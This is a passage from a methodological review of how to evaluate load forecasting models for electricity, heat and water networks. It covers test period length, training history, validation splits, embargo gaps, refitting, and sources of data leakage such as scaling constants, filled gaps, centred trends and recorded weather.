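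The results described as "consistent" still varied fairly widely between quarters. The Transformer's error was 20% higher in April to June than in July to September, a difference of 1.97 points, while the largest gap between the three networks within any one quarter was 0.75 points. The choice of test quarter therefore affected the score more than the choice of network, and two published scores can differ simply because they cover different months. Some close rankings also changed from quarter to quarter. KNN beat weekly persistence in three quarters and narrowly lost to it in July to September, and the LSTM and the xLSTM swapped places between the first quarter and the second.

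These figures come from a single year, so the effect of the season can't be separated from the effect of that year's weather. In each run, the networks also had to forecast months that were missing from their training data. With a longer record, the differences between quarters might be smaller.

Heat forecasts would probably show smaller errors on a July to December test than on a full year. In the heat study, Ramachandran and colleagues identified the weeks of 2019 in which their models together had the largest and smallest errors. The hardest week was 14 to 20 January in two districts and 8 to 14 April in the third. The easiest was 5 to 11 August in two districts and 15 to 21 July in the third. A test on the second half of 2019 would have included all the easiest weeks and none of the hardest. The ranking uses the MAE, which favours summer because the load is low then. Even so, a utility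 that plans its boilers for January should not rely on a test that covers only July to December.

### How much history the model needs

The London study also varied the amount of training data while keeping the test period fixed at October to December 2013. The training data came from the months immediately before the test period. Weekly persistence had an nMAE of 12.79% throughout. The networks in this table started from a model pretrained on artificial load profiles for typical German customers.

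| Training data | Months covered | KNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | August to September 2013 | 15.81 | 14.87 | 16.56 |
| 4 months | June to September 2013 | 15.79 | 15.24 | 16.76 |
| 6 months | April to September 2013 | 16.40 | 13.46 | 15.06 |
| 9 months | January to September 2013 | 12.59 | 11.56 | 11.20 |
| 12 months | October 2012 to September 2013 | 11.24 | 10.84 | 10.91 |
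| 15 months | July 2012 to September 2013 | 11.22 | 10.77 | 10.95 |

With six months of history or less, every model in the table had a higher error than weekly persistence. The networks, including the xLSTM, had lower errors than persistence by 1.2 to 1.6 points with nine months of history and by 1.6 to 2.0 points with twelve. The errors of the LSTM and the Transformer hardly changed between twelve and fifteen months. When only two months of real data were available, the artificial profiles reduced the networks' errors by about 2 points on average, but persistence was still more accurate.

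The months covered seem to matter more than their number. Going from two to four months of training data did not improve the Transformer. Adding January to March cut its error by nearly 4 points, although those months are further from the test period than the ones it already had. The KNN result suggests why. KNN forecasts by averaging past loads, so its forecast can never exceed the highest load in the training data. A KNN model trained on April to September has no loads from dark winter evenings to average, and two more months of spring data made it slightly worse. Adding January to March supplied the missing loads, and adding the previous October to December reduced the error by a further 1.35 points.

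This experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because each longer history contains both more days and more seasons. An older study, *A Genetic Algorithm Approach for Modelling Low Voltage Network Demands* (Giasemidis, Haben and colleagues, 2016), varied length and season separately. It estimated the demand of unmetered homes in Bracknell by assigning each one the recorded profile of a similar metered home. The assignment was calibrated on blocks of one to eight weeks from six seasons, and all the results were tested on the same year. The blocks that began in late September 2014 and early January 2015 gave the lowest errors. Since the blocks had the same lengths in every season, the difference came from the season. This evidence is indirect, because the task was not forecasting and both of the best blocks lay inside the test year, which a forecasting test would not allow.

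By this standard, the water study had enough history. Its shortest record, that of the control, has 489 days before the cut. Setting aside 10% for validation leaves 440 days, or more than 14 months. The London result comes from household electricity in one city, and forecasts for a water network may need more or less history. Still, it suggests that a record with only six months before the cut is a poor basis for judging a neural network, which may lose simply because its training data lacks a winter.

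### Other test lengths and the reasons for them

The heat study's test is twice as long as the water study's. Ramachandran and colleagues held out the last 52 weeks of a four-year record so that the test would include every season, the holiday and school periods, and every public holiday. This left 1,091 daily examples for training and validation. They also criticise earlier heat studies for using short records, including one of 33 days, one of 68 winter days and others of three to four months, because these omit the transitional seasons and can't show differences between years.

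A test of 52 weeks is one day short of a normal year. If it ends on 31 December 2019, it starts on 2 January and leaves out New Year's Day, one of the days with the worst forecasts. The study discusses errors on New Year's Day, so its dates may have been slightly different. Holding out 365 days (366 in a leap year) or 53 weeks includes every holiday in the test.

The two studies come from the same group and the same town, and the length of the records probably explains the difference, though the water paper doesn't give this reason. A 52-week test would have left 488 days of history in areas A and B, 366 in area C and 307 in the control. The control's history would have run from March 2018 to 1 January 2019, without a complete January or February. Half a year was the longest round test length that left all four areas with more than a year of history.

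*A Lightweight Multi-View Approach to Short-Term Load Forecasting* tests on the final year of data, validates on the year before and trains on up to four earlier years. When a record ends mid-year, the test may be an incomplete year. The paper's record of Panama's national load ends on 27 June 2020, so the test covers only the 179 days from 1 January, roughly the opposite half of the year from the Brønderslev test. This period also coincides with the pandemic, which caused a lasting fall in consumption that none of the models' inputs could reflect. The score therefore measures the models' accuracy in the first half of 2020 and may be a poor guide to their accuracy in an ordinary spring.

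The same paper's Ontario record also ends mid-year, in September 2024, yet its test set contains January 2023. A reader can't work out the test period from the stated rule alone, so a published test should give the first and last day of each part of the data.

Even a two-year test period may not be enough for rare events. In *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, Debnath and Mia (2026) trained on 2015 to 2020, validated on 2021, and tested on 2022 and 2023 for five electricity grids in the United States and Europe. They note that the test years include the European heatwaves of summer 2022 and a cold winter in North America. They defined a heatwave or cold snap as at least three consecutive days with temperatures among the most extreme 5% for the month. These spells made up 6.2% to 9.8% of the test hours, or roughly 45 to 72 days in each grid. At the same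 rate, half a year would contain only 11 to 18 such days, which might all belong to one or two spells. The most severe event in the record, the winter storm that caused widespread blackouts in Texas in February 2021, fell in the validation year, so it was not in the test.

Moosbrugger and colleagues used a shorter main test, a single quarter, so that 12 months of training data would come before it. A single quarter is risky for choosing a model, as Harkin and Liu (2024) show in their study of prices in Ireland, *Forecasting Day-Ahead Electricity Prices in the Integrated Single Electricity Market*. They cite the view that tests of a week or a few weeks are too short and that several months is the minimum. They ran 11 tests, one for each quarter from January 2020 to September 2022. Each test used training sets of about six months, one year and two years, though the longest set was under two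 years for the first tests.

The best model stayed the same from one quarter to the next in only three of ten cases. The decision-tree method XGBoost was best in five quarters and a network with a single linear unit in four. The longest training history gave the best results in five quarters, one year in four and six months in two. Prices are a harder test than load, since they rose steeply with the price of gas during these years, and in London the same model was best in all four quarters. The Irish result is still a reason not to choose a model on one quarter when conditions are changing.

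### Fixing the cut date

The decision is easier with a small calculation. Let $N$ be the number of days in the record, $T$ the number of test days and $v$ the share of the earlier data that goes to validation. To leave at least a full year for training, the record must satisfy

$$(1-v)(N-T)\ge 365 \quad\text{or}\quad N\ge T+\frac{365}{1-v}$$

With 10% for validation, the second term is 406 days. A 26-week test needs a record of at least 588 days (about 19 months), and a 52-week test needs at least 770 days (about 25 months). All four areas in Brønderslev have enough data for a half-year test, but only A and B have enough for a full-year test.

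The threshold of 365 days is a rule of thumb that rests on the London result and on the simple argument that the model should have been trained on every season. A developer can apply it in this order:

1. Choose the last day of the record. Drop later data only for a reason that can be stated, such as a faulty meter, and say what was dropped.
2. Hold out a full year if the record is long enough under the rule. Otherwise hold out 26 weeks, and if that isn't possible either, 13 weeks.
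3. Count back from the last day to find the cut date. Whole weeks give every day of the week the same number of test days.
4. For each month in the test, count how often it occurs in the training data, after removing the validation data. A month with a count of zero tests the model on a season that it has never been trained on.
5. Fix the date before scoring any model. The choice of period can move the score by more than the choice of network, so a developer who tries several dates could simply pick the most flattering one.

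For records that end on 31 December 2019, the steps give these dates:

| Length of record | Test period | Days before the cut | Training days with 10% for validation | Earlier examples of the tested months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 October to 31 December 2019 (13 weeks) | 274 | 247 | None, apart from 1 October |
| 2 years | 3 July to 31 December 2019 (26 weeks) | 548 | 493 | One |
| 4 years | 1 January to 31 December 2019 (365 days) | 1,096 | 986 | Two or three, depending on the month |

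With one year of data, no test length meets the rule. A half-year test would leave 183 days of history, about as much as the networks had in London when they did worse than persistence. A 13-week test leaves nine months, which was enough in London, but only because those nine months included a winter. The developer should treat the result as a first check against weekly persistence in one season and repeat the test after collecting another half-year of data. Until then, weekly persistence or another simple method may be safer.

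With two years of data, a half-year test is the best compromise. A full-year test would leave 365 days before the cut, only 329 of them for training, so the training data would miss about five weeks of the year. A half-year test leaves half of the calendar untested, and the last day of the record determines which half. No 26-week period can include days from all four seasons. A record that ends on 31 March 2020 would give a test from 2 October 2019, with 60 days of autumn, 91 of winter and 31 of spring. That would suit a heating company much better than the Brønderslev dates. A company whose record already runs to December would have to wait three more months for such a test or discard nine months of data.

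With four years of data, there is little reason to test on only the final half-year. Testing on the full final year leaves three years of history, and the London errors had levelled off after about one. In the heat study, the median error in one district hardly changed when the researchers refitted the model each year on a growing history. These results don't rule out a benefit from more history, but they suggest that a developer loses little by holding out the last of the four years, which adds a spring and a complete winter to the test.

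## Drawing the validation data from the training period

The validation data come from the data before the cut date. One of the two Brønderslev studies uses a tenth of those data for validation, and the other uses a fifth. The choice of days matters as much as their number, because settings that suit May might not suit November.

### What the validation data decide

A neural network trains in repeated passes through the training data, called epochs. The error on the training data keeps falling, but the error on other data usually starts to rise at some point because the network begins to memorise individual days. Early stopping uses the validation data to find that point. In the heat study, Ramachandran and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 epochs, stopped after 50 in a row without a lower validation error, and restored the version of the model with the lowest validation error.

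Developers also use validation data to choose settings that they fix before fitting, such as the size of a network. Azzone and Baviera (2021), in *Neural Network Middle-Term Probabilistic Forecasting of Daily Power Consumption*, forecast daily electricity use in New England up to a year ahead with a small network called NAX. They tried six network sizes, two activation functions (the rule that turns a neuron's inputs into its output), six learning rates, four batch sizes, four strengths of a penalty on large weights and four lengths of history. Of the 4,608 combinations, they kept the one with the lowest error in 2011. They also compared NAX with three other kinds of model on that year. Even choosing a simple reference can need validation data. ChandraMohan chose one on 42 validation days, and warns that the choice can overfit such a short period.

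None of these choices should use the test half-year. Suppose that 20 versions of a model all have a true nMAE of 10%, and that chance moves each measured score by about 0.3 points. The lowest score will average about 9.4%. A developer who chooses on the test data and publishes that score makes the model look about 0.6 points better than it is. Choosing on validation data makes the validation score too low in the same way, but the test score of the chosen version still averages 10%. Early stopping on the test data has the same effect as choosing on it, since each epoch adds a version to choose from. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) reports that practitioners often choose settings on the test set.

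### The last weeks before the test

The simplest choice is the last stretch of the history, because every validation day then comes after all the training days, as in the test. This works well when the test falls in the same season as the validation days. Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*, chose settings for a university building in Delft on 90 days from early November to early February and tested on the next 57 days, to the end of March.

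In the Brønderslev water study, the validation and test seasons would not match. In areas A and B, the last tenth of the 670 days before the test is 67 days, from 27 April to 2 July 2019. The last tenth would start on 9 May in area C and on 15 May in the control. Only the two July days fall in a month that the test covers, so the developer would be using late spring and early summer to choose the stopping point for autumn and December. The validation period also contains several Danish public holidays between mid-May and 10 June, while the test period has none before Christmas.

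Ramachandran and colleagues write only that they used 10% of the training data for validation, so they may instead have picked the validation days at random from across the training period.

They specify the order in their heat study, with the first 872 daily examples used for training and the next 219 for validation. This places the validation days between about 28 May 2018 and 1 January 2019. Although they make up a fifth of a three-year history, they miss late winter and spring. The hardest weeks of the test year, as described above, were in mid-January and April. The validation measure was the mean squared error, which gives large errors the most weight. Errors in heat demand are usually largest when demand is high, so the stopping point probably depended mostly on autumn and December, and little on the summer.

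### A whole year before the test

A full year of validation data covers every month once. For monthly electricity demand in 35 European countries, *N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* (2020) uses the 12 months before the test year for validation, which gives only 12 values per country.

The validation year can still be a poor basis for choosing a model or its settings. *A comparative assessment of deep learning models for day-ahead load forecasting* (2023) trains on Portuguese load from 2013 to 2019, chooses settings on 2020 and tests on 2021. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* warns against choosing an influenza model for 2021 on 2020 alone, because 2020 was atypical. It recommends several validation periods, each later than its own training data.

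Debnath and Mia used only January to June of their validation year, 2021, for early stopping. They used July to December to check a correction to their forecast intervals. By the dates they list, the Texas winter storm of February 2021 falls in the first half of the validation year, although elsewhere they count it as part of the test. The stopping point for the Texas model may therefore depend heavily on that one storm.

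Validating on a whole year also requires a 912-day record, with 365 days for training, 365 for validation and 182 for the test. The longest Brønderslev water record has 852 days.

### Days picked at random

A validation set of 67 random days covers all the months in the history. But nearly every one of those days is next to a training day that is almost a copy of it, the same problem that makes a random test misleading. The validation error can then keep falling while the network memorises the training data, so training stops too late.

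Choosing validation data at random from the training period is a smaller mistake than choosing test data at random, because the test half-year still comes after all the other data and its score is still a fair measure of forecast accuracy. The developer may end up with a worse model, although random validation worked better in at least one experiment.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the test period fixed and changed only how the earlier data were split into training and validation sets. Their data are tables from areas such as insurance, cooking times and delivery times. Across 11 methods, choosing the validation data at random gave test results 2.17% better on average than using the last stretch before the test period, but the results were less stable, with a standard deviation 154% higher.

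They traced part of the gain to the training data. When the last part of the history before the test is used for validation, the model never trains on the days most like the test. Moving the training data closer to the test, with the same validation and test sets, improved three methods by 1.62% on average. So they put the validation data at the start of the history and trained on everything after it. This was 2.18% better than the usual design, and the standard deviation rose by only 17%.

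In areas A and B, the first 67 days run from 1 September to 6 November 2017, calendar months that the test also covers. But the oldest readings may be the worst. In the heat study, Ramachandran and colleagues discarded readings from before 2016, when metering was still maturing. The result may also not transfer to load, because load models use long lookback windows, which make random validation days overlap with training days far more than rows in a table do.

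### The same months a year earlier, or pieces of several years

For a test from July to December 2019, the validation period that best matches the season is 3 July to 31 December 2018. Using it removes 182 days from the training history instead of 67, and in area C and the control these days are the only earlier examples of those months. The developer also has to decide whether to train on January to June 2019. Training only on days before the validation period leaves 305 days in areas A and B and 124 in the control, which is too few. Training on days before and after it leaves enough, but the model then learns from later demand, which makes the validation score somewhat too good. This matters only if it favours some candidate models over others, and it probably favours flexible models most, as random splits did.

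Taking short pieces from several years leaves more data for training. Shu and Lampos (2024), in *DeformTime*, forecast influenza-like illness in England and two US regions and tested on four seasons, with the nine preceding seasons as history each time. Their validation data are three 60-day pieces, which surround the start, peak and end of an influenza season. Each piece comes from a different one of the last three seasons before the test. (The text and a figure caption differ on which season supplied which phase.) The model therefore has to do well in all three phases, and the validation result doesn't depend on a single season.

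For the water study, a similar design might take two weeks each from September and November 2017 and from August, October and December 2018. That is 70 days, about as many as the tenth that Ramachandran and colleagues used, and all are in calendar months that the test covers. Any two weeks can be unusually wet or warm, so five separate two-week periods are safer than one ten-week block.

A developer can also validate on every part of the history in turn. *A Trainable Reconciliation Method for Hierarchical Time-Series* (2021) divides the training period into ten consecutive blocks and holds out each one once, so every candidate needs ten fits. The method is a second model that adjusts the forecasts of a first one. If the first model has been fitted on the whole period, its forecasts for the held-out block are too good, and so is the second model's score. The first model therefore has to be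 refitted without that block each time. The same applies to any load model that corrects another model's errors.

### How wide the gap must be

A validation block in the middle of the history needs an embargo on both sides. If the windows have lookback $L$ and horizon $H$ and the validation origins run from $a$ to $b$, a training window with origin $t$ shares no hour with any validation window when

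$$t \le a-(L+H)\quad\text{or}\quad t \ge b+(L+H)$$

For the eight-day windows of the earlier examples, the developer again drops seven daily origins on each side of the block.

When all the training data are earlier than the validation data, the weaker rule $t \le a-H$ is enough. Validation windows can use training load as input, because an operator would have it too, so only the forecast hours must not overlap. The same rule applies at the boundary between the history and the test period.

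| Lookback $L$ | Horizon $H$ | Distance between origins, training data earlier | Distance between origins, training data on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 day | 2 days |
| 168 hours | 24 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| 168 hours | 168 hours | 7 days | 14 days |
| 672 hours | 24 hours | 1 day | 29 days |

$L$ is the furthest back that any input reaches. The Brønderslev water model takes its inputs in 24-hour blocks, but one block is the demand from a week earlier, so its $L$ is at least 168 hours.

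Albelali and Ahmed describe a common way to break the rule, which is to cut the whole record into windows before dividing them. Cutting the windows within each block avoids this but wastes data, since a fortnight holds only seven complete eight-day windows.

Removing shared hours doesn't make neighbouring weeks independent. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) recommends leaving enough distance between test and model-building data to avoid correlation between them. In two of the Erbil homes, days two weeks apart still had a correlation of about 0.5, so the gap should be at least $L+H$.

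The embargo also leaves few training days when the validation days are chosen at random. If a tenth of the days are in validation and training days must be at least eight days from any validation day, a day is usable for training only if it and the seven days on each side are all outside the validation set. The probability of this is $0.9^{15}$, or 21%. The table compares the options for area A, with 670 days of history, a week-long lookback and a day-ahead horizon. The full gap applies wherever training data follow the validation data.

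| Validation data | Days | Of these, in July to December | Training days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last tenth, 27 April to 2 July 2019 | 67 | 2 | 603 |
| Random tenth | 67 | About 31 | About 140 |
| First tenth, 1 September to 6 November 2017 | 67 | 67 | 596 |
| Same dates in 2018 | 182 | 182 | 474 |
| Five fortnights | 70 | 70 | 530 |
| Whole preceding year | 365 | 184 | 305 |

For this record the five fortnights look best. They match the test in season and leave well over a year for training.

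### Refitting before the test

Once the settings are fixed, the developer can refit the model on the training and validation data together before scoring it on the test. Azzone and Baviera, for example, fitted NAX on 2008 to 2010, chose the settings on 2011, refitted on 2009 to 2011 and tested on 2012. One of the settings was the length of the history. The validation error fell as they extended it to three years and rose with a fourth. The MAPE in 2012 was 1.74%, against 2.50% for the next best model. These forecasts used the temperatures measured in 2012, which an operator would not have known in advance, so an operator could not have matched this accuracy.

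Refitting gives the model newer data. If validation takes the last 67 days in area A and the developer doesn't refit, the last training day is 26 April 2019, 249 days before the end of the test. Refitting shortens the gap to 182 days. In the heat study, Ramachandran and colleagues tested the version that early stopping had selected, so by the last test day the newest training example was 583 days old.

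The gain from refitting is probably small when the history already contains each season several times. Cai and Ye's 1.62% gives a rough indication, though it comes from other kinds of data. The gain should be much larger when the validation block contains the only example of a season. In the London study, adding January to March to the training data cut the Transformer's error by nearly 4 points. A developer who validates area C on July to December 2018 therefore needs to refit, or the model will be tested without having trained on those months.

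Some researchers deliberately don't refit the model after validation. *Hopformer* (2026), a study of a Transformer for forecasting, keeps the model's parameters fixed, and the Portuguese study doesn't retrain its model either. The advantage is that the researchers know the validation error of the exact model they test. After refitting, no validation data are left to check whether something went wrong.

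Network size, lookback length and the length of the history carry over directly. A penalty on large weights may need adjusting, because some software sums the training errors instead of averaging them, so the same penalty has less effect when there are more data.

The number of epochs is hard to choose when retraining with the validation data added. The heat study has 872 training examples, which in batches of 32 give 28 weight updates per epoch. Adding the validation data makes 1,091 examples and 35 updates per epoch. If the best version came after 100 epochs, it had received 2,800 updates. Training on the larger set for 100 epochs would give 3,500 updates, while keeping to 2,800 would mean stopping after 80 epochs. Neither keeping the number of epochs nor keeping the number of updates is certain to be right.

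Vasulkar and colleagues avoid the problem by holding out a small part of the training data in every refit. They refit their local models each day on the preceding 365 days. XGBoost uses the last 14 days of that year for early stopping, and the LSTM uses the last 10% of its training sequences. The settings stay as chosen on the 90 validation days. The drawbacks are that the weights are never fitted directly to the most recent days and that the stopping point again depends on one season.

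### Whether the choices hold in the test season

Azzone and Baviera kept the settings from 2011 for four more years and refitted only the weights, each time on the three preceding years. The MAPE was 2.13% in 2013, 2.00% in 2014, 2.52% in 2015 and 1.70% in 2016. NAX beat the next best model in every year except 2015. This is good evidence that settings chosen on a whole year can keep working for several years, at least for total daily use in a large region.

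Individual settings can be much less stable. *Regularization methods for the short-term forecasting of the Italian electric load* (2021) fits linear models with penalties and chooses the penalty strengths on the year before each test year. Between the validation years 2016 and 2018, six of the seven strengths changed, four by a factor of ten and two by a factor of a hundred. The forecasts may have changed little, since the error is often nearly the same over a wide range of strengths, but the exact value chosen on one validation year is not very reliable.

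The Delft study gives some evidence of how settings chosen in winter perform in other seasons. Its best model was TimesFM, a large pretrained network whose weights stay fixed, so validation decides only settings such as how much past load it takes as input. With settings chosen on data from November to February, its error was 43% below weekly persistence, both in the test and over 566 days from September 2022 to March 2024, which included a full summer. The winter choice evidently did no great harm in summer. But Vasulkar and colleagues call the longer comparison exploratory, because it includes the days on which they chose the settings. They also didn't score other settings in summer, when different ones might have done better.

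Settings chosen before the test can also go out of date during it. *A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting* (2020), on patient numbers at emergency departments, starts from 730 validation days and chooses the settings anew for every test day. It compares several selection rules, from taking the settings that did best on the previous day to taking those with the best average over the whole validation period. A single day's results are very noisy, while a two-year average reacts slowly to change. Refitting every model daily also takes a lot of computing time.

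A developer can check whether the choice of settings is stable, without using the test data, by selecting them twice, for example once on the fortnights from 2017 and once on those from 2018. If the same settings score best both times, or the two selections score almost equally on both sets, the choice is probably safe. If each selection scores badly on the other year's fortnights, the record is too short to choose settings this finely, and a simpler model with fewer settings is the better candidate for the test.

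## Keeping later information out of the model

Information from the test half-year can reach the model even if the developer fits it only on earlier days, because the code that prepares the data often runs on the whole record before anyone splits it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, defines leakage as developing a model with information that would not be available for the prediction. By that definition, filling a gap or scaling a series can cause leakage even if the training data contain no test days.

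Preparing the model's inputs twice for a few origins in the test period, such as midnight at the start of 15 July 2019, catches most of these leaks. One set comes from the full record and the other from a copy that ends at the origin. The two sets should be identical, and any value that differs depends on later data. Any value missing from the second set, such as that afternoon's temperature, won't be available in real operation either.

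### Scaling constants

Neural networks train better when all their inputs have a similar size, so developers often map the load onto a range from 0 to 1:

$$z_t=\frac{y_t-y_{\min}}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}$$

Min-max scaling leaks later information into the model when the minimum and maximum come from the whole record instead of the training data. Suppose that a city's load lies between 100 and 500 MW in the training data and reaches 560 MW in December of the test period. Scaled with the training minimum and maximum, the December peak becomes 1.15. Scaled with those of the whole record, it becomes 1, and the highest training load becomes 0.87. If a network's final layer can't output more than 1, its forecasts can't exceed 500 MW with the training scaling. With the whole-record scaling, their upper limit is exactly the December peak, which wasn't known when the test period began in July.

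It makes no difference to a plain linear regression whether the scaling constants come from the training data or the whole record, because the coefficients adjust to the scale. The largest scaled value in the test period can show which was used. If it is exactly 1, the constants almost certainly come from the whole record. A value below 1 is inconclusive, because the record's peak may lie in the training data.

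*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares five kinds of leakage in classification tasks and pairs every leaky run with a clean run on the same split. Scaling on all rows and training on test examples are both leakage, but they give the model very different amounts of information. The paper also warns that scaling on all rows is not always safe. Load forecasting needs more care than classification because the developer scales the same series that the model forecasts.

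Xing and Kaheh (2026), in *Fair Benchmarking in Short-Term Load Forecasting*, avoid this leak by taking the constants from 2021 and 2022 and testing on July to December 2023. Their results show how much input preparation alone can change a score, even without leakage. They trained the same LSTM twice, once on a row of ready-made features for each hour, including the calendar, the weather and selected past loads, and once on an unbroken window of past hours. $R^2$ was 0.626 with the ready-made features and 0.970 with the unbroken window.

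The RMSE fell from 0.140 to 0.002, which looks like an improvement of more than fifty times. But $R^2$ and the RMSE together imply the standard deviation of the load on the scale used:

$$\text{SD}=\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}$$

This gives about 0.23 for one version and 0.014 for the other, so the two RMSE figures are on different scales. Relative to the spread of the load, the error fell by a factor of about 3.5, which is still far more than most published gains from a new type of model. The LSTM had looked much worse than LightGBM, a decision-tree method with an $R^2$ of 0.994 on the ready-made features, but it came close when given suitable inputs. A reader who sees one model beat another should therefore check that each had inputs that suit it.

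### Filled gaps and corrected outliers

Suppose a water meter sends no readings from 10 p.m. on Sunday to 3 a.m. on Monday. The load was 30 cubic metres at 9 p.m. and is 9 at 4 a.m., and the developer fills the gap with a straight line between them. The filled values at 10 and 11 p.m. are 27 and 24, which depend on the 4 a.m. reading. A forecast made at midnight uses these values as inputs, and a model that continues the line predicts 21, 18, 15, 12 and then 9, the reading at 4 a.m. The values used to score the forecast from midnight to 3 a.m. are also points on the line, so the model gets a perfect score for hours that nobody measured.

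To keep later readings out of the model, forecasters can fill gaps in the inputs using only earlier readings, such as the one from the same hour a week before, and leave filled hours out of the score. ChandraMohan uses a forecast origin only if the 336 hours before it are complete, and passes older gaps to the Chronos models as missing values.

Outlier correction can also change the test data. In their heat study, Ramachandran and colleagues found impossible negative readings and large spikes. They smoothed the series with a Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits a short curve through the points on both sides of each hour. They then flagged the hours that deviated most and replaced them with the sum of the series' trend and seasonal pattern. The cleaned series runs to the end of 2019, so the correction appears to cover the test year.

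Removing negative readings is reasonable, since no customer draws negative heat. But the filter can also flag a real surge in demand, and the smooth value that replaces it is easier to forecast. The correction evidently didn't remove every abrupt change, because demand drops almost vertically on 6 November 2019, one of the model's worst test days. A developer can show how much the correction affects the score by reporting how many test hours it changed, and the score with and without those hours.

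### Trends that look ahead

Many load models receive the trend of the past load as a separate input. The usual way to compute a trend in hourly data is a centred moving average over 24 hours:

$$m_t=\frac{1}{24}\left(\tfrac12 y_{t-12}+\sum_{j=-11}^{11}y_{t+j}+\tfrac12 y_{t+12}\right)$$

The trend at 11 p.m. on Sunday therefore depends on the load up to 11 a.m. on Monday. A model that has both the trend and the load up to midnight can recover part of Monday exactly. Subtracting neighbouring trend values gives

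$$\tfrac12\left(y_{t+11}+y_{t+12}\right)=24\left(m_t-m_{t-1}\right)+\tfrac12\left(y_{t-12}+y_{t-13}\right)$$

The inputs contain every term on the right-hand side, so the model can compute the left-hand side, which is the average load of two neighbouring hours on the forecast day. It can do this for every pair from midnight to 11 a.m., including the morning peak, which is usually the hardest part of the day to forecast.

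In the heat study, splitting the inputs into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder lowered the best MAE in each of the three districts by 12 to 15%. The methods section doesn't specify whether the filter used for the split was centred. If it was, some of this gain came from data from the forecast day. Even then, that data would explain only a minor part of the model's lead. In one district, the model's MAE was 116.0 kWh without the split and 101.7 with it, against 173.6 for the best competing model.

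A trend contains no later information if it comes from a trailing average of the preceding 24 hours, or from a decomposition redone at each forecast origin using only the data available by then. The trailing average lags by about half a day, so it will probably bring a smaller gain.

### Recorded weather in place of forecasts

An operator who forecasts Monday's load on Sunday has only a forecast of Monday's temperature, but many published tests use the measured temperature. Suppose each degree of cold adds 100 kWh to a district's hourly heat demand and the weather forecast is 1.5 degrees too warm. A model that has learned this relation perfectly will forecast 150 kWh too little demand in every hour, but it will have no error in a test that uses recorded weather.

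Vasulkar and colleagues measured the difference for their university building by giving the same pretrained model weather data from three sources, with everything else unchanged. The sources were measurements from a Dutch weather station, the ERA5 reconstruction of past weather, and archived forecasts from the European system IFS. Over 57 days, the MAE was 19.968 kWh with either the station measurements or ERA5, and 20.137 kWh with the forecasts. Recorded weather therefore improved the score by only 0.8%. This is reassuring for similar buildings in late winter, but it provides little evidence about heat networks.

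The more a model gains from weather inputs, the more it can generally gain from using recorded weather instead of forecasts. When Xing and Kaheh removed the weather inputs from their electricity model, the RMSE rose by 5 to 7%. In the heat study, adding the outdoor temperature lowered the MAE by 26% in one district and by 32 to 33% in the other two. Ramachandran and colleagues write that they used actual weather instead of forecasts, which suggests that they used temperatures from the forecast day. However, they define every input as a series that ends at the forecast origin. If the second description is right, their weather inputs contain no later information.

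The realistic design uses weather forecasts issued before the forecast origin, in both training and testing, so that the model learns how much weight to give them. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) forecasts the French national load a day ahead from several providers' temperature and cloud forecasts. Errors in the weather forecasts then affect the measured accuracy of the load forecast, as they would in operation.

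The weather record also needs to be checked for repeated data. In the Erbil household data, recorded weather didn't improve the forecasts. Neupane thinks the most likely reason is that most of the weather record, including almost all of the test period, appears to repeat one year's sequence. Comparing each day's temperature with that of the same date a year earlier would reveal the repetition, since real measurements rarely match.

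### Customer groups in the Brønderslev water study

Ramachandran and colleagues grouped customers for their new water model using two profiles of each meter. One is the meter's average week, taken across "all weeks over the entire time period of the data". Read literally, this includes the 26 test weeks, but it could also mean only the period before the test.

Suppose a workshop in area A uses 100 litres an hour on weekday mornings and closes on the day the test starts. Its average for those hours is 100 litres over the earlier data but 79 over the whole record. The lower figure could place the workshop in a different group, so the grouping would reflect a closure that nobody could have foreseen.

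The weekly profiles are only one of several steps that could have let later information in:

| Step | Description in the paper | Open question | Probable effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average week of each meter | Mean over the entire period of the data | Whether the period ends at the cut date | Small, because it changes only which group a meter joins |
| Second profile of each meter | Covers 12 weeks, to capture seasonal behaviour | Which 12 weeks | Small |
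| Seasonal part of past demand | An input alongside the demand of a day and a week earlier | How the filter works and which dates it covers | Possibly large if the filter looks ahead |
| Weather | Recorded maximum temperature and humidity for the 24 hours to forecast | None, since the paper states it openly | Modest, and probably largest in summer |

The grouping leak would help only the new model, since the wavelet CNN has no customer groups. The leak is unlikely to explain the new model's lead of 4.9 percentage points in area A. The poultry farm's cycle occurred about 15 times before the cut date, so a grouping based only on data from before that date would very probably have found it too. The gains in the other three areas are so small that even a slight leak could account for them.

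The weather inputs probably matter less than in the heat study, because the researchers found that water demand correlated only moderately with the weather. But recorded humidity indicates whether it rained, and rain reduces garden watering in July and August.

The utility could check the grouping in an afternoon by recomputing both profiles from data up to 2 July 2019, counting the meters that change groups and scoring the model again. For the weather, it would need archived forecasts for the second half of 2019.

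### Pretrained models and public load data

Pretrained forecasting models such as Chronos and TimesFM are trained on large collections of series, mostly from public archives. When such a model is tested on public load data, choosing a cut date can't guarantee that the test data is unseen, because the model's training data may include the test period. ChandraMohan makes this point about his Portuguese electricity meter data, which may be in Chronos's training data.

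Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through 22 published models. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of the models. Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on the Australian electricity demand data, which were also used as supposedly unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM. Many overlaps are hard to spot because the same data appear under different names. The Portuguese data are called both "Electricity" and "ECL", and "Elecdemand" is part of the Australian data with the values divided by 1,000.

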